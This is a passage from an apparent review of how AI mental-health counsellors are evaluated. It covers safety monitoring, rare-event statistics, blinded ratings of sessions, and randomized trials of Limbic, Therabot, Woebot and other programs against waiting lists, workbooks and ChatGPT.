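Few trials are large enough to trigger such a rule. In PSY-CHAI, 88 people were assigned to AI feedback, and the team attributed no serious adverse events to the treatment. If the true rate of an event is *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* people is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 88 people, a true rate as high as 3.4% is therefore compatible with seeing no events. Only 48 of the 88 completed the final social anxiety questionnaire, so the limit is about 6% for an event that the team could discover only then.

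The rule also applies to the safeguards. A program that responds properly to 30 disclosures in a row could still be missing one in ten. If a reviewer approves 500 messages without a change, up to 0.6% of messages might still need one. At that rate, a program would send each participant an average of about one faulty message for every 200 it sent them.

Comparing rare events between groups is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, a trial needs

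*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

These are realistic rates for suicide attempts. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites an analysis of antidepressant trials with 130 attempts among 19,639 depressed patients, or 0.7%. No single trial of an AI counsellor is likely to recruit 9,400 people. Researchers can use more common outcomes, such as deterioration, as an early warning, though a program that doesn't worsen those outcomes could still raise the risk of suicide. They can also pool trials, but only if the trials define harm the same way. Health services can continue counting suicide attempts after launch.

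### The Alena trials as a worked case

*Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* (Garvert, McFadyen et al., 2025) reports two trials of Alena, a smartphone app that teaches CBT through fixed lessons and worksheets. Alena does not hold conversations, and the trials compared it with a waiting list, but they are a useful model because safety was a primary outcome of the first trial and the researchers checked for harm every week.

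Each week, both groups answered a question about new, serious health problems, including having to see a GP for a new reason. A clinician who did not know participants' groups judged whether each report met an international definition of a serious adverse event.

| People reporting an adverse event | Alena | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (women aged 18 to 35) | 7 of 52 | 8 of 50 |
| Second trial (adults aged 18 to 75) | 20 of 124 | 21 of 124 |

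The one serious event was a hospital stay for Covid, which the researchers judged unrelated to the app. Nobody reported a severe negative effect from using it.

The two groups were not checked for harm in quite the same way. The app group answered an extra question about negative effects of the app, and a technical fault lost the waiting-list group's reports from the first week. Both flaws would make the app look worse, so the similar totals are somewhat reassuring. However, dropout may have made the app look safer. In the second trial, 19 of the 124 people with the app gave no symptom score at eight weeks, while everyone on the waiting list gave one, and some of the 19 may have left because they felt worse.

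The numbers are also small. In the second trial, the 95% interval for the difference between groups runs from about 10 percentage points fewer people with adverse events in the app group to about 8 points more. The results give the share of people whose SPIN score fell by at least ten points but not the share whose score rose by as much, so it is unknown how many people got worse. The team registered the first trial, which had safety as a primary outcome, only after collecting the data.

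A trial of AI counsellors could copy the weekly survey and the blinded clinician, ask both groups the same questions, and also count cases of deterioration and dangerous replies. It would need a faster way to handle emergencies, since a weekly survey may come days too late.

### After the last session

The Sona user with concrete suicide plans was identified at the 30-day follow-up, so protection has to continue after treatment ends. Of the people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start of Sona's second phase and completed the follow-up, 46% reported them again. A clinician should be on duty whenever a follow-up questionnaire asks about suicide.

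Participants need to know from the start when the program will end, because some people grieve when a chatbot shuts down. In the last week, a clinician can ask each person how they are, update their crisis plan and, if they agree, write to whoever will care for them next. People who are still unwell should be offered further treatment, whichever group they were in. If the program stays available, the monitoring has to continue too, because participants who have spent weeks learning that somebody responds to a disclosure may still expect a response.

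### One disclosure in each group

Suppose that Ruth, a participant with moderate depression, writes late on a Saturday night that her family would be better off without her.

If Ruth is in the AI group, the program asks directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, and she says yes. The software displays a crisis line and alerts the clinician on duty, who rings within 15 minutes from a number Ruth saved at enrolment. If she did not pick up, the clinician would text her, then try her emergency contact, then call the local crisis service. Ruth picks up. She has no suicide plan and no intention of acting, so they go through her crisis plan together, and a psychologist assesses her on Sunday. The team logs a non-serious adverse event, with the time of each step and a judgement on the program's reply.

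If Ruth is in the clinician group and sends the same message to her therapist's inbox, nobody may read it until Monday. The protocol should therefore connect that inbox to the same alert and clinician on duty. She may instead mention it only in passing at the end of Tuesday's session. An experienced therapist is more likely to notice the remark, ask her about it directly and extend the session. A student might take it for a figure of speech, or might recognise the danger but need a supervisor's help immediately, so the protocol must name a supervisor who is available during each session.

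The therapist then completes the same form that day, and the same outside clinician judges whether the event was serious. Without that form, the trial would report a suicidal participant in the AI group and none in the clinician group, although Ruth was equally at risk in either.

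## Blind ratings of written replies and single sessions

Studies in which judges blindly rate the work of AI counsellors and clinicians need few of these precautions, because no participant receives a course of treatment. The judges are clinicians in some studies and members of the public recruited online in others.

The human benchmarks vary just as much. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found ten studies of AI for treatment support, half of which used invented cases. Their benchmarks included family doctors, psychotherapists in training, a licensed psychologist and CBT therapists.

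### Replies to five invented patients

Guided internet CBT is the fairest setting for comparing single replies. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, used a Danish course for functional somatic disorder, in which people have persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. They invented five patients and wrote a message from each, with typing errors.

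Four psychologists who had guided patients through the course wrote the human replies. They had a median of 12 years' clinical experience, though two did not yet hold Danish authorisation as psychologists. They had up to 30 minutes for each message and typically took 18. The AI replies came from Llama 3.1, a freely downloadable model, which the researchers ran on their own computers. They gave it the same summary of the course as the psychologists and used its first answer each time, whatever the quality.

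Fifty-four clinicians, who also averaged 12 years' experience, then rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | AI replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Keeping to the treatment protocol | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Only empathy showed a clear difference, with the program scoring 0.22 points higher (interval 0.08 to 0.37). Lamm and colleagues consider this difference too small to be meaningful.

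Thirty of the raters also left comments, which were more critical of the program than the scores were. Raters found its replies polished and well organised, but also generic, and sometimes so sympathetic that they failed to challenge the patient. A reply like that could encourage someone to keep avoiding activities they fear. Raters found the psychologists' replies less tidy but more personal, with concrete suggestions for what to change. Lamm and colleagues suggest that the comments and scores may differ because a single question about quality is too crude to detect such faults, or because people are more likely to comment when they have a complaint.

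The blinding was only partly successful. Raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones (71% overall, compared with 50% expected from guessing). They often said they picked a human because the style was informal or uneven. In other studies that Lamm and colleagues cite, people judged responses labelled as AI to be less trustworthy and of lower quality. Clinicians who suspected that a reply came from an AI may therefore have marked it down, or marked it up if they liked the technology. The researchers did not measure the clinicians' attitudes to AI.

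The number of raters also makes the study look bigger than it is. They all judged the same five messages, so the confidence intervals show how much the result might vary with different raters, but not with different patients. Recruiting 500 more raters would narrow the intervals but would not show how the program would answer a different message, such as one that hints at suicide. Lamm and colleagues did not assess safety separately.

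The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the psychologists, because their replies were translated from Danish, while the program wrote in English. But Llama 3.1 was an old model by 2026, and a newer one would probably do at least as well.

### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

Judging a whole session takes a more detailed measure. The usual choice is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which an observer scores a CBT session on 11 items, each from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), for a maximum of 66. *Assessing Causal Pathways and Targets of Implementation Variability for EBP use* groups the items like this:

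| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| General therapy skills | Asking for feedback, understanding the patient, relating well to them, working as a team |
| CBT skills | Guided discovery, picking out the thoughts and behaviour that matter most, planning how to change them, carrying out CBT techniques well |
| Structure | Setting an agenda, pacing the session, using homework |

Guided discovery means helping patients reach their own conclusions through questions. By convention, clinical trials of CBT treat 40 points as the pass mark.

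Even trained observers differ in their scores. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, training consultants all scored the same 15 sessions. The intraclass correlation was 0.61, so roughly 60% of the variation in scores came from differences between the sessions and the rest from the raters. They agreed much better on the simpler question of whether a session passed, giving the same answer in 93% of cases.

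A session with weak technique can still get a passing total. Full marks for general skills and structure would give 7 × 6 = 42, enough to pass even with zero for all four CBT skills. A real session is unlikely to be that uneven, but AI counsellors sometimes show a milder version of the pattern.

In an early test with this scale, a human therapist clearly outperformed AI. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes an experiment by Acevedo and colleagues in which a psychiatrist experienced in CBT and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with someone playing a patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. Of these readers, 43% rated the psychiatrist very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was more likely to ask too few questions or fail to follow them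 up, and some readers remarked that the therapist sounded like an AI program.

A large panel of readers can't make up for having only one psychiatrist. Another psychiatrist might have done much better or worse, and 7% of the readers thought this one stuck too rigidly to the agenda. ChatGPT-3.5 is also far behind current models.

### Limbic's test against licensed therapists

A bigger study produced the opposite result in March 2026. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) arranged live text sessions for 227 people. A team from Limbic, the company that makes the system, led the study. The participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, according to *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* by Emora Health, a provider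 of children's mental health care.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a language model on its own, the same model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

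The added software, the Limbic Layer, does the clinical planning while the language model produces the conversation. It analyses each message for emotion, risk and clinical patterns, and guides the session through the stages of CBT, from setting an agenda to closing. It also checks the model's draft reply before the user sees it. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the study, adds that CBT clinicians wrote some of the layer's rules, and that Limbic trained the part that selects techniques on more than 650,000 patient interactions.

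Sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on average than sessions with a language model alone, and the layer helped all four models about equally. Limbic's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, reports that clinicians preferred the version with the layer 82.7% of the time. The 43% is easy to misread as a lead over therapists and hard to interpret by itself, since a rise of that size could take a weak session from 28 to the pass mark of 40, or an adequate one from 40 to 57.

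The models with the layer also outscored the therapists on every skill assessed, including empathy and guided discovery. Limbic reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. According to the blog post, this figure refers to the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, but Limbic's research summary describes the measure as "clinician wellbeing ratings".

The human benchmark was only 26 sessions by six therapists, according to both Emora Health and the blog post, so "the top 10%" means the best two or three sessions. Even if the 26 sessions were a random sample, there would be a 6% chance (0.9<sup>26</sup>) that none of them came from the true top tenth of therapists' work. The sessions were also not independent, because each therapist conducted about four. If scores for the same therapist's sessions correlate at 0.4, the variance formula for clustered patients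 gives a factor of 1 + 3.33 × 0.4 = 2.33, and the 26 sessions carry about as much information as 11 sessions by 11 different therapists.

Still, a lead this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the program delivered more skilful CBT, as judged by expert readers, than these six therapists did in one text session. It is much weaker evidence about experienced therapists. All six were licensed, but Limbic's summary does not give their years of practice, and newly qualified therapists are licensed too. The six also had to work by text, which handicaps therapists more than programs.

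Participants' ratings of the therapeutic alliance did not differ significantly between the AI and the therapists. Limbic presents this as "parity", but so few human sessions give that claim only weak support. If about 100 people talked to the version with the layer and 26 to a therapist, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.43 SD each way, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for either the therapists or the AI.

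The participants also had less at stake than patients do. The blog post reports an objection from the neuroscientist Michael Halassa that the participants knew they were evaluating an agent and had not come for care. Someone in that position has little reason to hide a painful fact or walk out.

Clinicians judged the layer better than the plain models at avoiding harm. But Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, points out that the study does not establish how often adverse events occur, how many people drop out or who fails to benefit. By the rule of three, even 100 sessions with no dangerous replies would be compatible with a true rate of one in 33 sessions.

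### Recovery among Limbic's users

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in everyday life. Some were members of the public in North America seeking wellbeing support, and others were NHS Talking Therapies patients who used the app alongside treatment by a human therapist. The layer is much more active in structured therapy sessions than in open conversation, so the researchers could compare people with more and less exposure to it. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of the users with the highest exposure recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with lower exposure.

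This gap does not show that the layer caused the recoveries, because exposure depended partly on users' choices. People who work through structured sessions may also do their homework and keep their appointments, and get better for those reasons. Improvement could also increase exposure, if people who start to feel better have more energy for exercises while those who feel worse just chat or give up. Starting severity may matter too, since someone with milder symptoms needs a smaller improvement to fall below the clinical cut-off.

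Such an effect can be large. In an invented example, the layer does nothing, and 60% of highly motivated users recover, compared with 25% of the rest.

| Exposure to the layer | Highly motivated | Less motivated | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% of users | 25% of users | 51% |
| Lower | 25% of users | 75% of users | 34% |

Limbic would then have found almost exactly the same gap even if the layer had no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences such as starting severity if they have recorded them, but motivation is hard to measure.

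Symptom scores were also scarce. Roughly 800 users, or 9% of the total, had tracked symptoms, according to the blog post. People who keep filling in questionnaires may be doing better than those who stop, as NHS England has found with its own patients.

In its summary, Limbic describes the link between exposure and recovery as an association, and according to the blog post, the paper calls for more research on clinical efficacy. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, goes further in the press release, calling safe, high-quality AI therapy "scientifically demonstrable", though he also says the company wants to work alongside clinicians. To test whether the layer itself helps people recover, Limbic could switch off the layer's therapeutic functions for a random half of consenting users while leaving the safety checks on for everyone.

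### A chatbot with more empathy than technique

A simpler system got a less favourable result in a study at Aarhus University by some of the researchers who had worked on the study of written replies. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress a single session of CBT from a chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the participants as students with problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. Each session lasted 30 minutes. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to defining the problem, trying a technique and wrapping up.

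Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the same 66-point scale. Only 30 of the 65 sessions reached the pass mark of 40, and Herbener told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions.

The study had no human group, so the researchers built a benchmark by pooling 18 earlier studies that had scored human therapists on the scale. The therapists averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot 38.1 after adjustment, but the size and even the direction of the gap depended on which studies the researchers used for comparison.

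| Human studies in the benchmark | Chatbot's score relative to therapists (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All 17 in the comparison | −0.30 |
| 6 of high methodological quality | −0.08 (not significant) |
| 5 of medium quality | +0.52 |

These figures are consistent only if the therapists in the remaining six studies scored far above the chatbot. A developer could therefore describe the same 65 sessions as worse than human therapy, about equal to it or clearly better, depending on the benchmark chosen. The high-quality studies are the most defensible benchmark, but with only six of them, a non-significant difference does not show that the chatbot and human therapists perform equally well.

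The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It did worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own conclusions and adapting a technique to their circumstances. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, which may have affected their judgement. However, clinicians in the study of written replies noticed a similar weakness, finding the program's messages generic without knowing their source.

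Limbic's program, by contrast, scored higher than the human therapists on guided discovery as well. The layer may account for this, because it selects the technique and keeps the session on course. The human benchmarks also differed, since Limbic's therapists worked by text, while most of those in the earlier studies probably spoke, because the scale's designers intended it for audio and video recordings.

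### From a better rating to a better recovery

A high score means that observers saw what they regard as good CBT. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether patients of higher-scoring human therapists recover better, with mixed results. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) summarise the meta-analyses in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*.

| Treatments pooled | Correlation between competence and outcome |
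|---|---|
| Various psychotherapies | From 0.03 (not significant) to 0.17 |
| CBT for mixed disorders | 0.24 |
| CBT for depression | 0.38 |

Suppose raters score a program one standard deviation (SD) above a group of therapists. If competence directly causes improvement, a correlation of 0.24 predicts that the program's patients will finish 0.24 SD better off, while a correlation of 0.03 predicts a negligible benefit. Even at the highest figure, 0.38, rated competence accounts for only about 14% of the variation in outcomes (0.38² = 0.14).

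In a study by Bergvall and colleagues, 29 psychologists at two Stockholm clinics each conducted a role-played session. They had delivered CBT for an average of 2.4 years, and 76% passed on a revised version of the scale. Their 85 patients improved substantially, but the patients of higher-scoring therapists did no better than the others. Perhaps nearly all of the therapists were good enough that their differences didn't matter. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues that fits this explanation. The most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst, though outcomes did not improve steadily with competence.

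The strongest evidence for ratings comes from a more specialised measure. Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, had five trained raters watch two videotaped sessions per patient and score them on a scale written for that treatment. Patients whose therapists scored higher improved more on both outcome measures. Raters who see more than one session and know exactly what the treatment requires may notice differences that raters using a general scale would miss.

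All of these studies concern human therapists, and skilled therapists tend to have other advantages, such as a good therapeutic alliance, which also predicts improvement. Bergvall and colleagues note that the link between competence and outcome is smaller in studies that adjust for alliance. Patients may also react differently to kindness when they know it comes from a program. Herbener raised this question with Dolan, asking whether a chatbot's positive regard serves the same clinical function as a person's. A blind study cannot answer it, because participants don't know whether a person or a program is replying, whereas patients in a real service would know.

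Ratings can become a poorer guide once developers build programs to earn them. Limbic's layer takes users through an agenda and a structured session, both of which raise scores on the scale. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a chatbot for clinical fidelity, using rewards generated by another model. An outside clinician, who did not know which version was which, then scored ten sessions with the original chatbot and ten with the trained one. The average score on nine of the scale's items, expressed from 0 to 1, was 0.19 for the original and 0.69 for the trained version. The trained chatbot may well be a better counsellor, but the clinician's scores measure how well it performs CBT, not whether anyone would feel better.

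Raters might also give fluent replies higher marks than they deserve. *TherapyGym* tested a crude form of this by filling replies with CBT jargon or making them longer, and neither change raised the scores. Polished writing is harder to separate from the quality of a reply. Clinicians in the study of written replies described the program's messages as well written but not challenging enough, and still gave them the same overall marks as the psychologists' messages.

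Finally, a single session leaves out much of what experienced therapists are supposed to be good at, such as reviewing homework the patient did not do, changing a plan that is not working, and keeping someone in treatment who wants to leave. Lamm and colleagues warn that language models tend to perform worse as exchanges get longer, so a good first session may overstate how well a program would do over a full course of treatment. Herbener is also cautious about the chatbot's scores, telling Dolan that similar competence does not make a chatbot and a therapist equally effective.

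Limbic has studied its app's use and results in other work, including a randomized trial against digital workbooks (*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*) and an observational study of NHS patients, led by Rollwage.

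## Trials against waiting lists, workbooks and other software

Ratings of a session cannot show whether anyone recovers, so developers also run randomized trials that follow people's symptoms for several weeks. The comparison group in these trials seldom gets therapy. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. Five compared a chatbot with a book or e-book, three with a waiting list and two with conventional care. The three waiting-list trials had 63% of the participants.

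A program can work better than a book or a waiting list and still be much worse than a therapist. The meaning of such a result depends on how much the two groups had in common.

| Comparator | What could explain a better result in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | The therapy techniques, the conversation, reminders, attention, hope |
| Information or a workbook | The conversation, and any extra reminders or attention |
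| The same software without the AI | The AI's replies |
| A general chatbot | The design of the therapy program |

### Why waiting lists inflate the effect

Subtracting the waiting list's improvement from the AI group's removes the effect of natural recovery. But the difference still includes the effects of everything that comes with treatment, such as daily reminders and the feeling of getting help.

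People on a waiting list may also do worse than if they had never joined the trial, because expecting an app in eight weeks gives them a reason to put off looking for a therapist. Participants know which group they are in, and most of these trials rely on questionnaires that they fill in themselves. Someone who has used a new app for a month may rate their mood more generously than someone still waiting for it.

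A waiting list is a realistic comparator for a health service whose patients wait a year for treatment. However, the resulting effect size is not directly comparable with one from a trial that used a stricter comparator.

### Therabot

The best-known trial against a waiting list tested Therabot, a counsellor built on a language model. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They trained Therabot on therapy dialogues they had written for the purpose, and developing it took more than 100,000 hours of human work.

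The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had depression, 116 had generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, with many in more than one group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they reported their own symptoms.

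The Therabot trial randomly assigned 106 people to the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four. The waiting-list group got access after week eight.

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in PHQ-9 score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
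| Advantage in anxiety (*d*, 95% interval) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Advantage in weight concerns (*d*, 95% interval) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had improved by 3.5 points more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list. That difference is well above the 1.7-point threshold that Kounali and colleagues found, but only just above the roughly three points that other researchers treat as the smallest meaningful change. The trial's threshold for improvement in one person is five points, which the average user passed but the average person on the waiting list did not. Only seven people dropped out over the eight weeks, so missing data is unlikely to explain the result. The intervals for anxiety and weight concerns are wide, however, running from a small or modest benefit to a very large one.

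National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, also cautions that nobody was blinded, about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, and about 60% had a university degree. Volunteers may have been unusually open to AI.

Users sent Therabot an average of 260 messages, but individual totals ranged from one to 1,557. They spent an average of about six hours with the app, which Dartmouth equates to about eight therapy sessions, though many people spent far less time.

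Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000. The rate per person is less reassuring, at 28 interventions among 106 people. The team tried to give both groups equal contact where possible, but only the Therabot group had staff checking its conversations, so the trial tested the program combined with human supervision.

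### How Therabot came to "match" therapists

The trial did not assign any group to treatment by a therapist. The claim that Therabot matched therapists comes from comparing its results with those of other studies. In Dartmouth's announcement, Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the improvements comparable to those from "gold-standard cognitive therapy" with outpatient providers. Eleven days later, NHPR's *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that trained AI bots could be as effective as human clinicians, or more so.

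The comparison is weak because it uses the improvement within the Therabot group. Dartmouth reports an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, but by week eight the waiting-list group's scores had fallen by more than half as many points as the Therabot group's. Natural recovery also accounts for part of any therapist's success rate, and how much depends on the patients. People who answer an online advertisement for an AI study may recover at a different rate from people whose doctor refers them to a clinic.

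The claim about the therapeutic alliance also rests on a comparison with published scores from outpatients. Users gave Therabot an average of 3.59 on a standard alliance questionnaire, which suggests they were willing to work with the program. But a user rating an app and a patient rating a therapist may mean different things by the same answer, and the two groups had different problems and expectations.

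Heinz and colleagues were more careful than the headlines, recommending a trial with an active control group and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length.

Those results are not yet available. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start, and that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs. In August, Heinz told Valley News (2026) that Therabot was still available only in research studies and that the team had trained its own model from scratch. The 2025 paper, however, describes a model fine-tuned on the team's dialogues. If the team has changed models, the published results are for an earlier version of Therabot.

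### Two AI therapies that did not beat the waiting list

A program compared with a waiting list does not always do well. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to one of two AI counsellors or a waiting list. Some of the same researchers ran PSY-CHAI. Both counsellors ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and were available every day for four weeks. One delivered CBT, with exposure and behavioural experiments. The other delivered psychodynamic therapy, which helps patients notice feelings they avoid and recurring patterns in their relationships.

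Scores on the SPIN, the social anxiety scale, improved in all three groups.

| Group | Improvement during treatment (*d*) | Advantage over waiting list after treatment (*d*) | Advantage one month later (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychodynamic therapy | 0.79 | 0.43 (not significant) | 0.65 (significant) |
| AI CBT | 0.72 | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.51 (not significant) |
| Waiting list | 0.54 | – | – |

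A developer testing either counsellor without a control group could have reported a moderate-to-large improvement. The improvement among people on the waiting list shows how much of that might have happened anyway.

The trial was too small to show that the counsellors had no effect. With 34 people per group, the 95% interval around a difference extends about 0.48 SD each way, and the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.5 SD. Later scores favoured both programs more strongly, but only one of the two differences was significant.

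Hlynsson and colleagues also cannot say how much anyone used the counsellors, because the software encrypted conversations on participants' own devices to protect privacy and the team kept no central record. Participants could flag a bad reply for a psychologist to review, but nobody did. The lack of flags is weaker evidence of safety than a comparison with Therabot's 28 interventions might suggest, because Therabot's staff looked for problems themselves, while Hlynsson's team relied on participants to report them.

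### The same exercises in a workbook

Giving the control group something to read makes the test harder. The first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot compared Woebot with an e-book about depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that over two weeks, students who used Woebot improved more in depression than students who received the e-book, with an effect size of about 0.44, but not more in anxiety. The e-book may not have included exercises, so Woebot's advantage could have come from either the CBT or the conversation.

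In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, Limbic's researchers randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the company's app, Limbic Care, or to a digital workbook. Both covered the same lessons and exercises in the same order for the problem each person chose (low mood, worry or poor sleep). A language model in the app took people through the exercises in conversation, while workbook users read the text and filled in boxes. Nobody was in therapy at the time, and the researchers paid people for answering questionnaires but not for using the materials.

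| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| People reporting an adverse event | 37% | 38% |

People used the app nearly four times as long as the workbook but improved no more. Some of the difference in use is a measurement error, because 10% of the workbook group printed their copy and the software could not track reading on paper. The app's users found it easier to use and more personal, but they were no more satisfied overall.

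The team planned a non-inferiority trial but analysed it as a superiority trial. A rough calculation from the reported averages gives a 95% interval for the difference in PHQ-9 change that runs from about 0.8 points in the workbook's favour to 0.8 in the app's. For the GAD-7, the interval runs from about 1.4 points in the workbook's favour to almost zero, though the workbook group started a point more anxious and so had more room to improve. An extra benefit of even one point from the app's conversation therefore looks unlikely.

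It is less clear that either treatment worked. Sixteen minutes of reading is very little therapy, and the trial had no untreated group to show that it could distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Limbic's researchers argue that people who used either version for longer improved faster, and that scores fell further than they usually do on a waiting list. But people chose how much to use, which weakens the first argument as it does the company's figures on exposure. The second is doubtful because the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points in four weeks, almost exactly as much as Limbic's two groups did in six, though that group was probably more depressed to begin with.

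The researchers also looked for people who had benefited more than others. Anxiety fell more among app users who completed more "guided sessions", in which the program explores a problem and then selects an exercise, but users chose these sessions themselves. Anxiety and depression fell at similar rates in these users and in people who had read the workbook. The guided-session users did better only on a measure of daily functioning.

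### The same course without the AI

The strictest software comparison removes only the AI. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa et al., 2026) reports a trial that did this with a Japanese online CBT course that people complete without a therapist. The researchers randomly assigned 1,187 adults to the course with AI feedback, the course without it, or a waiting list.

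Each of the six weekly sessions included a 15-minute video and an exercise in which people wrote down a distressing situation, their thoughts and their feelings. In the AI version, an animated character responded with sympathy and a matching expression. The software also gave advice, for instance when someone had entered a feeling where the exercise asked for a thought. In the other version, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that they would use "the latest technology", so participants did not know which version they had, which is rare in trials of AI counsellors.

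The feedback kept more people doing the exercise, with a little over 40% of the AI group still doing it by week six, compared with about 30% of the other group. There was no corresponding improvement in depression scores.

| Average PHQ-9 score | Start | Week 7 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course with AI feedback | 8.79 | 7.90 | 7.37 |
| Course without AI feedback | 8.73 | 7.75 | 7.17 |
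| Waiting list | 8.81 | 8.28 | 7.86 |

None of the differences between groups was significant. The results are consistent with the AI feedback having helped by about half a point at most. However, neither version beat the waiting list, so it is unclear whether the trial could have detected an effective treatment in these people. Only 36% scored above the usual cut-off for depression at the start, so many had little room to improve. About half also skipped the exercise in the first week. In an earlier trial with 60 people per group, the same course without AI beat a waiting list by 0.65 SD.

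Two further analyses are unreliable. In the first, people who received a sympathetic message in week one had about ten times the odds of continuing. But only people who had done the first exercise could receive one, and people who start are more likely to carry on. In the second analysis, So and colleagues included only people who had at least mild symptoms and had attended three sessions. Among them, the course without AI did better than the waiting list at week seven, and the course with AI had fewer people above the cut-off three months later. Selecting people by attendance undoes the randomization, especially as the AI affected attendance.

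The trial provides little evidence about current programs because its software was an older system trained on 28,718 previous exercises, not a language model that could hold a conversation. It does show that keeping people in a program does not necessarily make them better. Limbic's trial found the same with much newer technology.

### A therapy app against ChatGPT

A developer of an AI counsellor also has to show that it is better than the general chatbot people already have on their phones. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. Solution-focused therapy is a brief, structured method in which people describe what they want to change and choose a small first step. A third group received nothing for three weeks and was told not to use a chatbot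 for psychological help.

Compared with the control group, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Neither program had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. Part of both programs' PHQ-9 advantage came from a 0.64-point rise in the control group's scores, which may have been due to chance with so few people.

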